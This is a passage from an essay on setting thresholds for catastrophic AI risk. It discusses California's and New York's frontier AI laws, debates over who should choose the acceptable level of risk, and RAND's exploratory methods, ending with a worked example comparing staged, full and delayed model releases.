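American state laws require less. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). They must also send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

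New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its language on developers' safety frameworks is the same as that of California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York opened registration in November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

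The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill to replace the original RAISE Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This definition quantifies the harm but not its probability, so it only partly supports Jackson and colleagues' view that these laws are part of a shift towards measurable risk thresholds. Developers must set thresholds for deciding whether an AI model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". They could apparently comply by testing capabilities, without building a causal risk model.

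There is a case for leaving the method open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify what they report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that officials will struggle to compare companies that define and assess risk differently, though they can check whether each company followed its own framework.

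Developers' practice is closer to the state laws than to what the modellers hope for. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Developers do run uplift studies, which could supply inputs to a risk model.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A risk model could supply some of that evidence, but long chains of reasoning weaken safety cases too. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true.

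### Who should choose the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, object more to who sets the limits than to the use of numbers. They argue that governments have not decided how much risk from AI the public should bear, so AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis, held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. When experts also make the decision, he held, that is a sign of an autocratic society.

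Starr's work shows why choosing a risk threshold is not purely technical. He distinguished individual risk, the annual chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit on individual risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose an AI system created a 1% chance each year of a disaster that killed a million people. Spread over 8 billion people, the individual risk would be about 1 in 800,000 a year, far below Starr's limit, but many people would still find the system intolerable. A risk model can calculate both risks but cannot determine which should count, so there is good reason to leave the threshold to elected governments and the regulators who answer to them.

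Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about history. They present American safety thresholds as largely the result of broad democratic deliberation, yet the Atomic Energy Commission kept its implausible 1960s reactor estimates from the public.

Modellers can also reply that a decision made without numbers still involves a guess about the risk. Suppose a developer expects a release to bring $2 billion in benefits, and the only serious danger is a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The release makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%. Anyone who approves it is assuming that, even if they haven't written it down. This is a strong reply to people who object to numbers as such, but it does not answer Khlaaf and Myers West, who want to know why the developer should be the one to decide whether to take the risk.

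Dividing the modelling work could answer part of their criticism. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge those models using information of their own. The workshop also produced a warning that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. These measures could let outsiders see which assumptions kept a system's estimated risk below the limit, though neither would settle how much risk is acceptable.

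### Effects on the organisations that use them

Mattis argued that EBO increased the demand for information, put staffs in charge instead of commanders, and assumed too much predictability. There is little evidence so far that risk models have harmed AI companies or regulators in these ways, mainly because few of their decisions have depended on such models, but the conditions for similar harm exist.

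To keep a model's list of assumptions up to date, modellers would have to watch threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI. This is sensible, but the demand for information could easily grow because there is no clear limit on how much to monitor. Workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, since updating only on a fixed schedule wastes effort when nothing has changed. New York's bill uses a fixed schedule by default, with large developers submitting a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI.

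Procedure could also displace judgment. Commitment 8 of the EU code requires providers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Naming an owner makes it harder for a decision to pass through a process without anyone being responsible for it, although the four sets of duties also add procedure.

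The military comparison is only partly useful for risk thresholds. Mattis wanted commanders to be free to depart from a plan when the enemy surprised them. A risk threshold exists partly to stop a developer from releasing a profitable system when the risk is too high, so it is meant to override some of the developer's judgment. That becomes a fault when the threshold rests on a bad estimate, or when nobody has the authority to stop a release that meets the threshold but looks dangerous.

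False confidence is the most likely of the three harms, and listing a model's assumptions is not enough to prevent it. In RAND's *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012), Davis describes how analysts commonly show a policymaker their assumptions, wait for agreement and then present the results. He thinks they should also show how to hedge in case the assumptions are wrong, even if the policymaker finds every one reasonable.

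### Planning without a best estimate

Davis's advice to planners in 2001 was to explore many assumptions instead of relying on one. RAND researchers had worked this way since the early 1990s, and they call the method exploratory analysis. It is meant for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know with confidence which model describes the problem, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. All three apply to AI catastrophes. In outline, the method works like this:

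1. List everything that could vary, including the structure of the model itself.
2. Narrow the list to what could affect the decision, without dropping a possibility because it is unconventional or controversial.
3. Build a simple model, with perhaps three to 12 variables, and add detail only where a variable proves important.
4. Vary all the inputs together and see where each option succeeds or fails.
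5. Pick a few test cases that pose different kinds of difficulty, and use them to compare and improve the options.

Varying the inputs together matters because two conditions that are harmless separately may be disastrous in combination. An analyst who changes one input at a time from a central case would miss such combinations.

Robust decision making, a related method from RAND, automates much of the search. A computer tests a strategy in many simulated futures, then looks for conditions common to most of its failures. In Davis's water-management example, two groups of futures contained 75% of a strategy's failures. In one group, the population grew fast and people voluntarily saved little water, so the strategy was inadequate. In the other, growth was slow and people saved water anyway, so much of the spending was unnecessary. Planners can look for ways to fix such weaknesses without first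 agreeing on how likely those futures are.

These methods still need a causal model, so they do not satisfy someone who thinks the causes are unknowable. But they use the model to find where a plan would fail, which is a more modest goal than predicting what will happen.

Some AI policy researchers already reason across several futures. Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), another RAND publication, describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse cancel out different amounts of them. Jackson argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents is useful in all four, and more so as the risks become more severe. His comparison is only partial, because he varies the risks but keeps the benefits large.

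### A release decision worked through

Consider a developer with a new AI model and three options: release it to everyone now, release it in stages starting with customers whose identity the developer has checked, or wait a year. Suppose that after listing and narrowing the uncertainties, two remain that could change the choice. One is how much the AI would help attackers, and the other is how quickly defenders would respond. The table gives the net benefit to society in arbitrary units:

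| Future | Full release | Staged release | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers, fast defence | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Little help to attackers, slow defence | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Much help to attackers, fast defence | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Much help to attackers, slow defence | −40 | −4 | 1 |

Full release does some good unless both uncertainties turn out badly. Staged release is the best option in only one future, but it is never more than 5 units worse than the best option. Waiting can be 9 units worse, and full release can be 41 units worse.

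The developer can also ask how likely the worst future would have to be to change the decision. If the other three futures are equally likely, staged release has the highest average for any probability of the worst future between about 3% and 48%. Two experts who put that probability at 5% and 40% should therefore both choose staged release. A third who puts it at 1% would prefer full release, so the three can focus on whether the probability is above or below about 3%.

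The next step is to improve the leading option, staged release. Suppose the developer adds a rule that freezes the rollout if monitoring shows attackers making rapid progress. If the rule reduces the loss in the worst future from 4 to 1 but adds half a unit of loss in each of the others, staged release falls short of the best option by at most 3.5 units, down from 5.

Like a fault tree, the analysis leaves out any future that nobody thought of. The scores are also guesses, and the case for staged release depends heavily on the −4, which assumes that the developer would notice the danger early and that limiting access would limit the harm. If the worst future scored −40 under staged release, as it does under full release, and the other three futures were still equally likely, staging would never have a higher average than full release. Waiting would then be the best choice once the chance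 of the worst future passed about 12%. The developer would therefore learn more from testing whether it could detect an attack and cut off access in time than from refining its estimate of how likely the worst future is.
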